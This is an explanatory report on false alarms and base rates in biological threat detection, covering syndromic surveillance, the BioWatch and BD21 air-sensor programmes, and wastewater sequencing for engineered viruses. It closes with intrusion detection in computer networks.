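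The 1% rate was generous, since it gives each data stream three or four false alarms a year. A city with 400 streams would have four a day. At a rate a city could tolerate, the algorithms would have caught even fewer of the outbreaks. The study used one hospital, and a large attack would show up at many, so the results apply more to small attacks than to large ones. But doctors would soon notice a large attack without any software.

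New York City had one of the country's most developed systems. In 2005, Sharon Balter and colleagues at its health department reviewed three years of alarms for vomiting and diarrhoea. They counted 98 citywide alarms and 138 local ones (for a single hospital or neighbourhood), about 79 a year in total from one group of symptoms. About three-quarters of the citywide alarms coincided with seasonal waves of norovirus and rotavirus. The department did not trace any of the local alarms to a confirmed outbreak, and the local outbreaks it learned of in other ways had not triggered an alarm.

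The seasonal alarms reflected real illness, but they were false alarms for a system meant to detect attacks. The system's record on local clusters is more damaging, because an attack would most likely begin as a local cluster, and the system had both raised false alarms about such clusters and missed real ones.

### The case for counting anyway

Many of the people who run these systems concede that the systems are poor at giving the first warning of an attack, but defend them on other grounds. One is that they can track a known outbreak. When flu arrives, daily counts show sooner than laboratory reports whether it is growing, which age groups it affects and when it has peaked. False alarms hardly matter for this purpose, because nobody is relying on the system to detect the outbreak.

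The counts can also reveal an increase spread too thinly for any one doctor to notice. After the blackout of August 2003, New York's data showed a citywide rise in diarrhoea. A follow-up study by the health department linked the illness to eating meat and seafood after the power failed.

Officials also value the systems for reassurance. Before the 2012 London Olympics, England's Health Protection Agency added emergency departments and out-of-hours doctors to its syndromic surveillance, partly so it could tell the organisers each day whether anything unusual was happening.

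The more sensitive a system is to an outbreak, the more reassuring a day without an alarm should be. By Bayes' rule, the absence of an alarm multiplies the odds of a threat by the share of threats missed divided by the share of harmless cases correctly passed over. For the first two days of the fast outbreak that Stoto and colleagues simulated, that ratio is about 0.5 divided by 0.98, so the absence of an alarm would only halve the odds that such an outbreak was under way. It would be much stronger evidence against an outbreak ten times the size. An official can fairly tell the public that there is no sign of a large outbreak, but has little basis for ruling out a small one.

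### Google Flu Trends and a moving normal

If a fixed formula gives too many false alarms, a model could instead learn what is normal from far more data. Google tried something close to this in 2008 with Google Flu Trends, which estimated US flu levels from people's searches. Engineers chose the search terms whose past frequency best matched the CDC's figures for doctor visits.

Google's flu model largely missed the first wave of the 2009 flu pandemic, which came outside the usual season. Google then revised it, but David Lazer and colleagues reported in *The Parable of Google Flu* (2014) that its estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks starting in August 2011. Even the CDC's three-week-old figures gave a better estimate of current flu. The researchers suspected that some of the search terms tracked winter more than flu, and that Google's changes to its search engine had altered what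 people typed. Google stopped publishing the estimates in 2015.

Outsiders discovered the drift because the CDC published the true figure every week. Operators of a model that monitors for biological attacks have no such figure to check it against. They will soon notice if an error in the model's baseline causes false alarms, but if the error makes the model less sensitive, they may see only a drop in alarms, which they would welcome.

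### The sensors behind BD21

In 2019, DHS began a programme called Biological Detection for the 21st Century (BD21), which was meant to replace BioWatch with a system that used learned anomaly detection. The main public account of the programme is GAO's *Biodefense* (2021), an audit for Congress.

BD21 would have used sensors that monitor the air continuously, instead of filters changed once a day. When an algorithm found something abnormal in their readings, it would switch on a collector and alert first responders, who would test the sample on the spot with portable equipment. A laboratory would then confirm the result with the same kind of DNA test that BioWatch uses. DHS hoped to cut the time to a confirmed detection from 12–36 hours to 4–9 hours.

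The sensors, known as triggers, draw air past a beam of ultraviolet light. Biological material tends to absorb the light and fluoresce, and the sensor classifies a particle as biological if the glow falls within a certain band of wavelengths. This is almost instant, but it can't identify an organism. Pollen, soil and diesel exhaust can all fluoresce in the same range as a pathogen.

DHS already knew about this problem from an earlier upgrade, the Biodetection Technology Enhancement programme, which would have added triggers to BioWatch. DHS abandoned the programme in September 2018 because of its cost and the triggers' high rate of false alarms.

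The triggers also missed biological material they were meant to detect. In May and June 2018 the Army tested four models at its Edgewood centre in Maryland. The Los Angeles Times obtained the report on those tests by the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, which assessed the technology for DHS. In 168 attempts with small particles of viral material, standing in for smallpox and similar viruses, the triggers detected the material eight times. That is a sensitivity of 4.8%, and with so many attempts the true figure under those conditions is unlikely to be above about 9%. The triggers failed to detect fine, unclumped anthrax spores, which experts say a skilled terrorist or a state weapons programme might produce.

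High rates of both false alarms and missed detections leave little room to adjust the threshold. A lower threshold would cause more false alarms from pollen and dust, and a higher one would reduce sensitivity that was already low.

The armed forces have used triggers for years in the Middle East and South Korea. They tolerate frequent false alarms because troops only have to put on masks and suits and take them off again. DHS was considering a more disruptive response. James McDonnell, the DHS official in charge, told the Los Angeles Times that if a trigger and the portable equipment both indicated a dangerous pathogen, he would "probably" seek to close a place like Pennsylvania Station in New York. But the Johns Hopkins report had recommended against buying the portable equipment, partly because civilian officials would wait for a laboratory test before ordering anything so drastic.

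McDonnell also hoped to have as many as 9,000 of the new devices in place by 2025. If each gave one false alarm a year, the country would have about 25 a day. To keep the national total to one a month, each device would have to average 750 years between false alarms.

### Teaching an algorithm to ignore pollen

DHS planned to address the false alarms by no longer using the alarm software built into the triggers. Under BD21, the triggers would only supply readings, and a separate algorithm would identify abnormal ones. According to GAO, officials expected the algorithm to do better mainly because it could combine several kinds of data, including weather readings, and learn how particles normally behave in a particular place. A later version would also compare readings from sensors in different locations.

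A fluorescence reading that would be alarming in January may be ordinary on a dry, windy day in April, when there is a lot of pollen in the air. A trigger with a fixed threshold can't account for the season, but an algorithm trained on readings and weather data from many such days could learn to expect the higher reading. Readings that rose across a whole city at once would also suggest pollen, while a rise that began at one sensor and moved downwind would be more suspicious.

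The programme collected background data outdoors in 12 places around the country in 2019 to build the first version. It tested a second version on more outdoor data from a single location. In November 2020, it began recording indoors at two sites in the New York area for a third. Staff removed readings taken during equipment maintenance. Each reading included its time and location, so that the final algorithm for one area would not be trained on data from another area.

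An algorithm can learn only what normal looks like from background data. No recordings of real attacks existed, so the developers simulated releases and added them to the real background readings. Some algorithms learned from examples labelled as background alone or background plus threat, and others learned from unlabelled data. The developers set aside part of the data for testing.

This is a sensible way to start, much like what Stoto and colleagues did with hospital records. But it measures only how well an algorithm detects simulated attacks. If the simulation assumes that a sensor responds to fine viral particles and the real sensor doesn't, the algorithm will do well in testing but miss a real attack. The programme planned further tests in a chamber, which would have exposed that kind of error.

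How much the 2018 results counted against BD21 depends on why the triggers failed. A better algorithm might have recovered a weak signal that the built-in software discarded, but it could not have helped if the particles produced no usable signal. The Johns Hopkins report described the triggers' "clear limitations" in detecting smaller particles, which suggests that the lack of a usable signal was at least part of the problem.

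### Why GAO doubted it

GAO mainly objected that nobody had ever developed or used an anomaly detection algorithm to find biological agents in the air of a civilian city. DHS officials said that the algorithms would "in theory" learn to ignore harmless particles as more data came in. GAO judged it too early to tell whether this would reduce false alarms. It wanted DHS to run the same sensors in the same place with both the old and new software and compare the false alarms. Officials said they intended to do this.

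Another worry was whether the data were varied enough. The Johns Hopkins laboratory had advised that the readings would need to cover all relevant sources of interference, such as diesel fumes and dust, and changes in season, temperature and humidity. Twelve outdoor locations are a small sample of American air, and indoor air can be very different. An algorithm trained on too narrow a sample would treat an unfamiliar but harmless event, such as nearby demolition work, as an anomaly.

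An algorithm that continuously updates its baseline could come to treat a slow or repeated release as part of the background, a risk GAO doesn't discuss in its report. Syndromic surveillance has the same problem. Some versions of the CDC's software leave a two-day gap between the baseline and the day they are checking so that the first patients of an outbreak don't raise the average, but this helps only if the outbreak grows quickly.

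GAO also questioned the steps that would follow an alarm. Preparing a sample in the field can introduce dust and other contamination, and health officials and first responders told the programme that the results might depend on the skill of whoever did it. The final laboratory test could recognise only agents for which a DNA test already existed, which undercut one of the main reasons for anomaly detection. If the algorithm detected a pathogen without such a test, the laboratory result would be negative, just as it would after a false alarm caused by pollen, and officials would need another way to tell the two apart.

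### Where anomaly detection looked worthwhile

In November 2020 the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research organisation that works for the government, finished a draft comparison of possible designs for BD21. For each design, it estimated the chance of detecting an attack, the false-positive rate and the expected casualties.

Expected casualties depended heavily on whether the collectors ran continuously or only after an alarm. Collecting only after an alarm would save a great deal of laboratory work, but nobody would take a sample if the algorithm missed the attack. Outdoors, the designs that worked this way had the highest expected casualties. The designs with the lowest combined anomaly alarms with continuous collection, so an alarm could speed up the response, and officials would still have samples if the algorithm missed the attack. The study also warned that local authorities might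 find the expected number of false alarms unacceptable if they had to respond to each one.

The results were better indoors, where large attacks are easier to detect. DHS decided to start there and to keep collecting samples continuously, with staff retrieving them daily as they do for BioWatch, until local officials trusted the algorithm. This would have delayed the hoped-for savings on laboratory work. The comparison found every design worth its cost, but all of its results depended on the algorithm working, and the algorithm was then only a limited prototype.

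### How the programme ended

In 2019 the House science committee called for DHS to shut down BD21, citing the eight detections in 168 attempts, according to HSToday. A bipartisan commission on biodefence later concluded that BioWatch was a failure and that the attempts to replace it, including BD21, had failed or were failing, according to Defense Daily's *Back To The Drawing Board For U.S. Bio-Threat Detection, Commission Recommends*. In February 2022 GAO's Christopher Currie told senators that false alarms were "still a big problem" that DHS had to overcome (Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, *Addressing the Gaps in America's Biosecurity Preparedness*, 2023).

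DHS had planned to decide in October 2021 whether to move BD21 into development. It was still analysing the options the following summer, and in June 2022 its under secretary for management put the programme on hold until DHS had assessed what capabilities it needed. Gary Rasicot, then head of the DHS office responsible, told a Senate panel this in July, according to Defense Daily's *DHS Puts BioWatch Replacement Program on Hold*.

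In *Addressing Weapons of Mass Destruction and Health Security Threats to the Homeland*, the written statement for that hearing, Rasicot (2022) said that local officials had "little-to-no tolerance for false alarms". Rasicot added that DHS had yet to find an affordable technology that could match BioWatch, which had given "zero false positives over the past decade". That claim is consistent with the absence of BioWatch alarms in 2013 and 2014. But DHS defines false positives narrowly, so the claim doesn't establish that there were no alarms in the later years.

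DHS does not seem to have publicly announced that it had cancelled BD21. On 20 March 2024, two officials testified about the office's work to the same House subcommittee. In *Weapons of Mass Destruction*, Sherman (2024), testifying for GAO, still listed BD21 among the office's significant efforts and noted that DHS had not shown that it was properly assessing whether the technologies were ready. In *Securing our Nation from WMDs*, Callahan (2024), testifying for the office, did not name BD21 in the section on biological detection. That section described a more modest effort to improve BioWatch with mature technologies, and Callahan called BioWatch the country's only operational system for detecting biological attacks.

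## Searching wastewater for unknown and engineered pathogens

BioWatch can detect only the pathogens on its list, while the BD21 sensors could detect something unusual in the air but not identify it. Metagenomic sequencing, which reads the genetic material in a sample without targeting organisms chosen in advance, could in principle detect unlisted pathogens and help identify them. Several groups now apply it to sewage, because a sample from one treatment plant contains traces of viruses from people across a whole city, including those who feel well and have not seen a doctor. This coverage would matter most for a "stealth" pathogen, one that spreads widely before it causes recognisable symptoms, because the outbreak would already be large by the time it affected hospital visits.

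The Nucleic Acid Observatory has produced the most detailed public account of a search for engineered viruses. The observatory began as a project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and is now part of the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, which renamed it SecureBio Detection in March 2026.

### Billions of chances for a mistake

The laboratory extracts short fragments of RNA or DNA from the sewage, and a sequencing machine reads both ends of each fragment. Each resulting "read pair" contains about 300 bases (the letters of the genetic code), or roughly 1% of a coronavirus genome, which has about 30,000. Software then compares the reads with databases of known genomes.

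Unlike a PCR test, a sequencer records pieces of a virus that nobody was looking for, and analysts can search the data again later if they learn what to look for. To detect the virus before then, the software needs a rule for which sequences are suspicious. An alarm for every unfamiliar sequence would be useless, because most of the reads come from harmless sewer bacteria and the databases of known sequences are incomplete.

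A system that searches wastewater for unknown pathogens has to apply its detection rule many times. All the BioWatch laboratories together test about 219,000 samples a year, while a large sequencing machine can produce 25 billion read pairs in a single run, and any of those pairs could produce a false match. If the rule judged every pair separately, its false-positive rate would have to be one in 25 billion to average one false alarm per run.

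Reads from the target are also very rare. The Nucleic Acid Observatory estimated that when 1% of a city's people catch Covid-19 in a week, about one read in 7.7 million comes from the virus. An early-warning system has to work with an even smaller share. The Nucleic Acid Observatory's *Outward Assembly* notes that the organisms behind the group's alerts typically account for far fewer than one read in a million.

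### Looking for a join

An existing virus that someone has substantially modified will have a junction in its genome where the familiar sequence stops and something that doesn't belong there begins. The group's software looks for reads that contain such a junction and flags them for a person to examine. This method is aimed at engineered viruses, and detecting a new natural virus would require a different one.

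Ordinary laboratory work also produces junctions. While staff prepare a sample, fragments from two unrelated organisms sometimes join to form a chimera, which the machine reads as one piece. Two chimeras rarely have their junctions at exactly the same point, but all copies of an engineered virus do, so the software raises an alert only when it has found the same junction at least twice.

In June 2024 the group published the results of two tests. For the first, it took the genomes of 35 viruses that infect humans, inserted random stretches of 500 bases, and simulated the reads that a sequencer would produce. It made a control set in the same way but without the insertions. The software flagged 1.2% of the reads from the engineered genomes and 0.003% of the control reads, a likelihood ratio of 400. (The group switched off the requirement for a second sighting in this test, because each simulated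 genome had its insertion in a different place.)

The sensitivity of 1.2% is low because it is measured per read. Most reads from an engineered virus come from unmodified parts of the genome, and no software could tell them from reads of the original virus. The software flagged 71% of the reads that a simple model predicted would be recognisable. An outbreak would also put many copies of the virus into the sewage, and the system needs to find the junction in only two of them.

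A later experiment, in September 2024, used real engineered material. Marc Johnson and Clayton Rushford of the University of Missouri divided a sewage sample into four and added a different engineered viral particle, derived from HIV, to each of three portions. According to the Nucleic Acid Observatory's *Testing genetic engineering detection with spike-ins*, the software detected all three. On average, it flagged 85% of the read pairs that contained a junction, somewhat better than in the simulation.

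This is good evidence that the software can recognise engineered material in sewage, but weaker evidence of early detection. Even the scarcest of the three particles supplied about one read pair in two million, nearly four times the share the group expects from the Covid-19 virus when 1% of people catch it in a week. The experiment also provides little evidence about false alarms. The software flagged nothing in the fourth portion, the control, but the published count covers only reads that matched the added particles.

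### Fourteen alerts from 35 billion read pairs

The second test published in June 2024 is more informative about false alarms. The Missouri laboratory had sequenced municipal sewage collected between December 2023 and April 2024, producing 35 billion read pairs. The software raised 14 alerts:

- Eight were chimeras of common gut viruses and bacterial ribosomal RNA, a molecule that all bacteria make in large amounts.
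- Five came from gaps in the reference databases that the software uses to rule out harmless sequences.
- One was a real engineered sequence, a harmless tool derived from HIV that laboratories use to carry genes into cells. The group thinks it was probably a laboratory contaminant.

The group counts 13 of these as false positives and says reviewers could dismiss them quickly. It regards the last as a correct detection and a fair test of the software, but for a health official worried about an attack, all 14 were false alarms.

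The number of alerts depends heavily on how many times the software must find a junction before it raises one.

| Sightings required | Alerts | Chimeras | Database gaps | Engineered sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 12,000 | not sorted | not sorted | not sorted |
| 2 | 14 | 8 | 5 | 1 |
| 3 | 4 | 0 | 3 | 1 |

With a threshold of one sighting, the software flagged about one read pair in three million, which still produced far too many flags for anyone to review. The rate was roughly 90 times lower than for control reads in the simulation, probably because the control reads all came from human viruses, while most reads in sewage come from bacteria with very different genetic sequences.

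Suppose that an engineered virus had been infecting 1% of the population every week, and that it appeared in sewage as often as the Covid-19 virus does. On the group's figures, the 35 billion read pairs would have included about 55 from the virus that the software could flag, along with 12,000 false flags. Only about one flag in 220 would have been real. But those 55 would have shown the same few junctions repeatedly, which is why requiring a second sighting of a junction helps so much.

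Requiring a third sighting eliminated the false alarms caused by chimeras but only two of the five caused by database gaps. Preventing false alarms from database gaps requires a better database, because the missing organisms are really in the sewage and their sequences keep turning up, just as harmless relatives of *F. tularensis* kept setting off BioWatch.

In seven of the eight chimeras, the viral and bacterial RNA shared four to nine bases where they met, which may have made that particular join more likely to recur.

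Accidental repeats also increase faster than the data. A laboratory that pools twice as many reads should expect about twice as many chimeras but four times as many coincidental pairs, because each chimera has twice as many others to match. Two sightings are therefore weaker evidence in a trillion read pairs than in 35 billion. Analysts can search smaller batches separately, but they may then miss a rare virus that appears only once in each batch.

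### A second laboratory, six times the rate

The group ran the same software on 25 billion read pairs of sewage data from a laboratory at the University of California, Irvine. The software raised 64 alerts, or 2.6 per billion read pairs, compared with 0.4 in Missouri.

Spot checks showed that many of the extra alerts came from a sequencing artefact in which a read switches to the opposite strand partway through and continues in the other direction. The group expected to be able to filter these out automatically but had not yet written the filter. It described 64 alerts as slightly too many to review by hand.

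One run of a large sequencing machine produces 25 billion read pairs. A health department that planned its staffing from the Missouri results would have expected about 10 alerts per run, but would have had more than six times as many if its laboratory performed like the one in Irvine. The false-alarm rate depends on the sewage, the sample preparation and the sequencing as well as the software, so neither figure is the software's true rate. Each new site needs its own period of measurement before anyone relies on its alerts.

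### What a second sighting costs

With a fixed amount of sequencing, requiring two sightings instead of one delays detection until roughly twice as many people have been infected. In a steadily growing epidemic, that takes one doubling time, which might be a few days for a fast respiratory virus or months for a slow one. The operator can avoid this delay by paying for twice as much sequencing.

Requiring a second sighting cut the flags in the Missouri data from about 12,000 to 14, which seems well worth the additional infections needed. Requiring a third would take about 50% more infections and remove only ten more alerts, most of which reviewers could dismiss quickly. That is much less worthwhile unless reviewers are very short of time.

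The group also estimated how early a working system would raise an alert. It assumed one run of 25 billion read pairs a week, at about $1.5 million a year, and required the same junction to appear in two different samples. For an engineered virus shed like the Covid-19 virus, the alert in the median simulation came after 0.2% of the monitored population had been infected, or 2,000 people in a city of a million. In one simulation in ten, it came after 0.5% or more had been infected. A smaller weekly run of 10 billion read pairs would cut the cost by 40% but raise the median to 0.4%.

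All of this depends on an assumption about how much of the virus reaches the sequencer, which varies widely. In *Inferring the sensitivity of wastewater metagenomic sequencing for virus detection and monitoring* (2023), later published in *The Lancet Microbe*, Grimm, Kaufman and colleagues combined sequencing data from four earlier studies with estimates of how many people were infected at the time. When 1% of the population caught Covid-19 in a week, the virus's expected share of the reads ranged from about 1 in 4 million in one study to 1 in 2.6 billion in another, a more than 600-fold difference. Differences in drainage systems and laboratory methods presumably explain much of this variation.

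The study used these shares to calculate the yearly cost of monitoring one site, counting a virus as detected after 100 reads. That threshold is close to the Nucleic Acid Observatory's standard of two sightings of a junction, which takes about 170 reads from an engineered virus if each read has a 1.2% chance of showing one.

| Conditions as in | Norovirus, by 1% infected | Norovirus, by 0.01% | Covid-19 virus, by 1% | Covid-19 virus, by 0.01% |
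|---|---|---|---|---|
| First Californian study | $52,200 | $141,000 | $271,000 | $6.89 million |
| Second Californian study | $86,800 | $144,000 | $144,000 | $1.98 million |
| Ohio study | $141,000 | $5.91 million | $11.8 million | over $1 billion |

Norovirus is fairly easy to find because it infects the gut and passes into sewage in huge quantities. Respiratory viruses are harder to find, and influenza did not appear in the untargeted data from any of the four studies.

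The 0.2% estimate used data from the first Californian study. Grimm and colleagues' figure for that study is about half the share the Nucleic Acid Observatory assumed, which would raise the estimate to around 0.4%. In conditions like Ohio's, the same system would not raise an alert until most of the city had been infected.

Laboratories can improve their chance of detecting selected viruses by using probes that pull them out of the sample before sequencing. With probes, the cost of detecting the Covid-19 virus by the time 0.01% of people were infected fell to $287,000 in one of the two Californian studies and $69,100 in the other. But someone has to choose which viruses the probes match, and Grimm and colleagues warn that this may make the method less sensitive to unexpected pathogens, which are part of the reason for sequencing everything.

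Falling sequencing prices help without that drawback. The Nucleic Acid Observatory later put the cost at under $1,000 per billion read pairs, an eighth of its estimate two years earlier. A $3 million grant from the foundation Open Philanthropy then allowed it to plan three of the large runs a week.

### The American network

SecureBio and university laboratories around the United States now pool their work in the Coalition for Agnostic Sequencing of Pathogens from Environmental Reservoirs (CASPER). *Deep untargeted wastewater metagenomic sequencing from sewersheds across the United States* (Justen, Rushford and colleagues, 2026) describes the network's first two years of data, which include 1,206 samples from 27 sites in nine states. The sites cover 13 million people, and the samples yielded 1.2 trillion read pairs. CASPER's measurements of Covid-19, influenza A and respiratory syncytial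 virus follow the trends in PCR tests and clinical records, so the network can track common viruses.

At the rates seen in Missouri and Irvine, 1.2 trillion read pairs would produce about 500 to 3,000 alerts. SecureBio (2026) reported in March that the growing volume had threatened to overwhelm its reviewers. A general-purpose AI model now reviews each flagged read first, with written criteria and access to a public tool for searching genetic databases. The models handle the clear-cut cases, which has cut the human workload by about 80%. SecureBio did not report how often they dismiss a read that an expert would have kept, which now affects the whole system's sensitivity.

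The same update describes the network's first detection of measles, which came from a single case in an area of more than a million people. The network has since detected measles 21 times. SecureBio cautions that these detections alone don't establish the network's sensitivity, because it would also have to count the monitored areas where someone had measles and the network missed it.

Speed is another weakness. The network's fastest warning so far reached local health officials on 16 March 2026, seven days after the sample was collected. An epidemic that doubles every three and a half days would quadruple in that time. SecureBio thinks it can cut the delay to five days, and eventually to three with much more money.

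Sequencing has one advantage over PCR in dealing with false alarms, because a read often contains enough information to explain the detection. In November 2025 the network found mumps in sewage downstream of an international airport. The sequence did not match the strains in circulation or the vaccine used in the United States, but it exactly matched a vaccine strain used abroad. The likely source was a recently vaccinated traveller. A PCR test for mumps might have shown only that the virus was present.

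The network has also found an engineered cytomegalovirus, a modified form of a common human virus. SecureBio's *Scaling a robust approach to pathogen early warning* traces it to vaccine development at one of the monitored sites. The software had correctly identified the virus as engineered, so dismissing the alert required knowing what researchers in the area were working on.

### The coronavirus that came from the laboratory

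In 2025, a contractor sequencing American sewage found fragments of the Covid-19 virus's spike protein gene together with what looked like synthetic material. The contractor told public health leaders that it could not rule out something malicious. The report reached them just before a holiday weekend. It was full of jargon and unlabelled diagrams, and it contained no explanation of how the samples were collected or why they were tested.

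It took several days and urgent consultation with experts to establish that the sequence was a contaminant introduced into the sample during laboratory work. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Why Metagenomic Surveillance Requires Investment in Decision-making Support, Not Just Technology* (2026) uses the case to argue that officials should be given a procedure for such reports, and attributes the time senior leaders lost to the lack of one.

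A similar case, possibly the same one, shows why contaminants are hard to screen out. *Evaluating Outward Assembly on a Surprising Junction* (Fields, 2025) describes a flag raised by the Nucleic Acid Observatory's software for a piece of the Covid-19 virus attached to a synthetic sequence. Nine separate read pairs contained the junction, far more than the two required. Repeated sightings are good evidence against a random chimera, but this joined molecule was real and had got into several samples, so the software kept detecting it.

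The investigators searched 22 billion read pairs for any that overlapped the junction, assembled those into a longer sequence, and then searched again with the longer version. The computation took under two hours and cost about $19. The synthetic part matched a plasmid, a small ring of DNA, that the laboratory processing the samples had been using. The laboratory also worked with the Covid-19 virus. In a wider search of 171 billion read pairs, the investigators found the junction only in the original handful of samples.

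The answer was fast and convincing, but it depended on knowing what was in the laboratory's freezers. An outside official with only the sequence would have found it much harder to reach. The episode also suggests that detections in samples handled by different laboratories should count for more than the same number from one laboratory.

### Bird flu from the dairy

Some false alarms occur even when the laboratory makes no error. During the 2024 outbreaks of H5N1 bird flu in American dairy cows, several wastewater sites suddenly began to detect H5 influenza. Health departments mounted expensive investigations because they worried that people were catching it. According to the Center for Health Security, the virus had entered the sewers from milk processing plants and from the washing of farm vehicles.

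These tests targeted only H5, and they correctly detected it. Deeper sequencing might show which strain was present, but a virus from a cow's milk can have the same genome as one from an infected farm worker. Sewage mixes material from every human and nonhuman source connected to the drains, and no test on the mixture can fully separate those sources.

Investigators needed a map of the drains and a list of the local dairies. By Bayes' rule, an H5 detection downstream of a dairy is weaker evidence of human infection, because the detector will often find H5 there even when no person has it. The Center for Health Security gives other examples of how much the setting matters. Anthrax in the sewage of Uvalde, Texas, is unsurprising because the bacterium lives in the local environment, while Nipah virus in Nashville, Tennessee, would most likely be a laboratory error.

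### Government plans in late 2026

Britain has two programmes. The UK Health Security Agency (UKHSA) launched the first, mSCAPE, as a pilot in January 2025. PHG Foundation's *Metagenomic sequencing in public health* describes it as covering up to 30 hospitals. A UKHSA summary lists priorities including severe respiratory infections, fever in returning travellers and unexplained brain inflammation, along with some environmental samples from the country's borders. UKHSA also plans to test the system with artificial sequences.

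Most of mSCAPE's samples therefore come from sick people. This raises the base rate, since a sample from a patient with an unexplained severe infection is far more likely to contain a dangerous new pathogen than a random sample of sewage. Doctors can also go back to the patient to check a surprising result. But somebody has to become ill enough to reach hospital first, so mSCAPE is less suited to detecting a stealth pathogen.

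UKHSA's *Sewage detectives* (September 2026) says that the sewage programme, PRISM, covers about 25 million people in England, using sites originally set up to look for polio, and has £3 million for its next phase. PRISM mostly tests for named viruses but runs an untargeted search in parallel. UKHSA intends to compare the results with those of other technologies before using them more widely. The differences between Missouri and Irvine suggest that UKHSA should make this comparison at many sites.

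The US government has proposed a programme called Biothreat Radar, and the CDC's 2027 budget request includes support for developing and deploying it, with metagenomic surveillance at ports of entry. Some modelling supports the general approach. *Strategies to Improve Detection of Novel Pandemic Pathogens* (Demarsh, Nascimento de Lima and colleagues, 2026) compared environmental sampling with syndromic surveillance and wearable sensors, and found that environmental sampling detected outbreaks fastest, although it lost its advantage when the pathogen was highly transmissible.

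Biothreat Radar's intended turnaround is 24 hours, compared with seven days at best for CASPER. That would be a large improvement in a real outbreak. In a false alarm like the one in 2025, officials would get the report sooner, but they would still need several days to find out it was false unless the investigation also became faster.

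## Detecting cyberattacks and hijacked AI agents

Computer networks, like sequencing machines, produce far more records than anyone can read, and nearly all are harmless. But attacks on large networks are common, so security teams can learn from real ones.

### Axelsson's calculation

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) describes a hypothetical small organisation with a few tens of workstations, a few servers and a couple of dozen users. Its computers write about a million log records a day. Two people a day try to break in, and each attempt leaves traces in ten records, so 2 records in 100,000 belong to an intrusion. One security officer, who probably has other duties, deals with the alarms.

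Suppose a detector flags all 20 of the day's intrusion records and wrongly flags one harmless record in 100,000. It raises 20 correct alarms and 10 false ones, so a third of its alarms are false even though it misses no intrusion records. If it flagged only 70% of the intrusion records, its precision (the share of alarms that are correct) would fall from 67% to 58%. If it flagged all 20 but also one harmless record in 1,000, its precision would fall to 2%.

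These figures are assumptions, and the assumed number of attacks is high because it includes failed attempts. If only successful intrusions count and there is one a year, the same detector raises 10 real alarms and 3,650 false ones a year. Axelsson expected the problem to get worse because faster computers would write more records and intrusions were unlikely to increase as quickly.

### Signatures and anomalies

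A signature is a description of known malicious activity, such as a string of text that a particular virus sends. A signature detector raises an alarm on anything that matches a signature, so it misses attacks that nobody has described yet. Broader signatures catch more variants of known attacks, but they also match more harmless traffic.

Anomaly detection can reveal new kinds of attack. On a network, the detection software learns which machines each person uses, at what hours, and how much data they read, then flags departures from that pattern. But people often do new things for good reasons, which causes false alarms, and a patient intruder can change behaviour gradually until the software treats the intrusion as normal.

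The journal version of Axelsson's paper, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), compared published test results with the required false-positive rate of one in 100,000. The anomaly detectors' rates were at least ten times too high. The best signature detector came close, but it was tested on simulated traffic, so its performance on a real network was unclear.

*Ruling the Unruly* (Teuwen and Zambon, 2025) reports that many security operations centres still rely heavily on signatures. *Ruling the Rules* (Vermeer, Van Eeten and Gañán, 2022) examines the 130,000 signature rules of a company that monitors hundreds of networks. Just 0.5% of the rules raised 80% of the alerts, and about 85% never raised any.

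### What grouping alarms changes

Axelsson's officer would investigate a suspicious event or user, not a single log record. The table shows the same detector applied to larger units, assuming its errors are independent. The last two rows also assume 24 users and intruders who use two stolen accounts.

| What counts as an alarm | Real alarms a day | False alarms a day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
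| One flagged record | 20 | 10 | 67% |
| A group of ten records with at least one flag | 2 | 10 | 17% |
| A group of ten records with at least two flags | 2 | 0.0005 | almost 100% |
| A user with at least one flag | 2 | 7.5 | 21% |
| A user with at least two flags | 2 | 1.5 | 58% |

Grouping alarms by user lowers precision on its own, even though it raises the base rate from one in 50,000 records to one in 12 users. The 20 real alarms merge into two, but the false ones are scattered across users and hardly merge. Requiring several flags on the same user improves precision, because an intrusion leaves several traces and independent errors rarely coincide.

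Errors on real networks are not independent, though. In the Illinois data, Yang and colleagues found an average of 0.14 alerts per machine in a four-hour window, with a standard deviation of 12.65. If alerts were independent, the standard deviation would be about 0.4. Alerts come in bursts, and very few of them relate to a successful attack, so several alerts on one machine are much weaker evidence than the table suggests.

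Over nine years, the detection rules at the company that Vermeer and colleagues studied raised 62.3 million alerts, and about one in 85,000 belonged to a known successful hack. Analysts selected 1.2% of the alerts for investigation, and one in 1,000 of those belonged to a successful hack. They grouped the selected alerts into 150,437 incidents, of which 106, or one in 1,400, were successful hacks. The improvement came from the analysts' selection, and grouping slightly reduced the share.

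Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, tested a more elaborate kind of grouping on a simulated company modelled on Google's published infrastructure. The software keeps a risk score for each person, device and service. A suspicious signal with weight w changes the risk r as follows:

new risk = 1 − (1 − r) × (1 − w)

Two signals, each with a weight of 0.5, raise the risk from 0 to 0.5 and then to 0.75, which is above the alarm threshold of 0.7. The risk halves every six hours. Signals from rules that fire often get less weight, so a nightly burst of the same warning raises the risk only slightly.

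| Method | Attacks found | False alarms a day | Attacks found within ten false alarms a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signatures | 73% | 4,640 | 0% |
| Anomaly detection | 56% | 317 | 7% |
| Rules with exceptions for known harmless activity | 60% | 62 | 52% |
| Risk scores, mild discount for common signals | 62% | 290 | 10% |
| Risk scores, strong discount | 62% | 30 | 49% |
| Risk scores that spread between linked people, devices and services, with the same exceptions | 71% | 19 | 71% |

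The best method combines all of these ideas, but local exceptions alone produce most of the improvement. Someone has to maintain the exceptions, and an intruder whose activity falls under one will go undetected.

The simulation also supports Axelsson's prediction about growth. With a limit of ten false alarms a day, one of the better methods found 62% of attacks, but only 32% after Canale multiplied the people and traffic by ten. These are best-case figures, because the simulated company logs everything and its records link up perfectly. On real login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory, which included staged attacks, Canale's methods found the attackers within the same limit only once.

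### What security analysts experience

Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), in *99% False Positives*, surveyed 20 people who work in security operations centres and interviewed 21. Of those surveyed, 14 agreed that their tools often produce false positives. The 99% in the title is one analyst's estimate. The interviews suggested that most such alarms were benign triggers, like about half of the Illinois alerts. In one case, though, the rule was poor. A customer sold furniture called a "drop table", which is also a database command that attackers use, so every sale set off an alarm.

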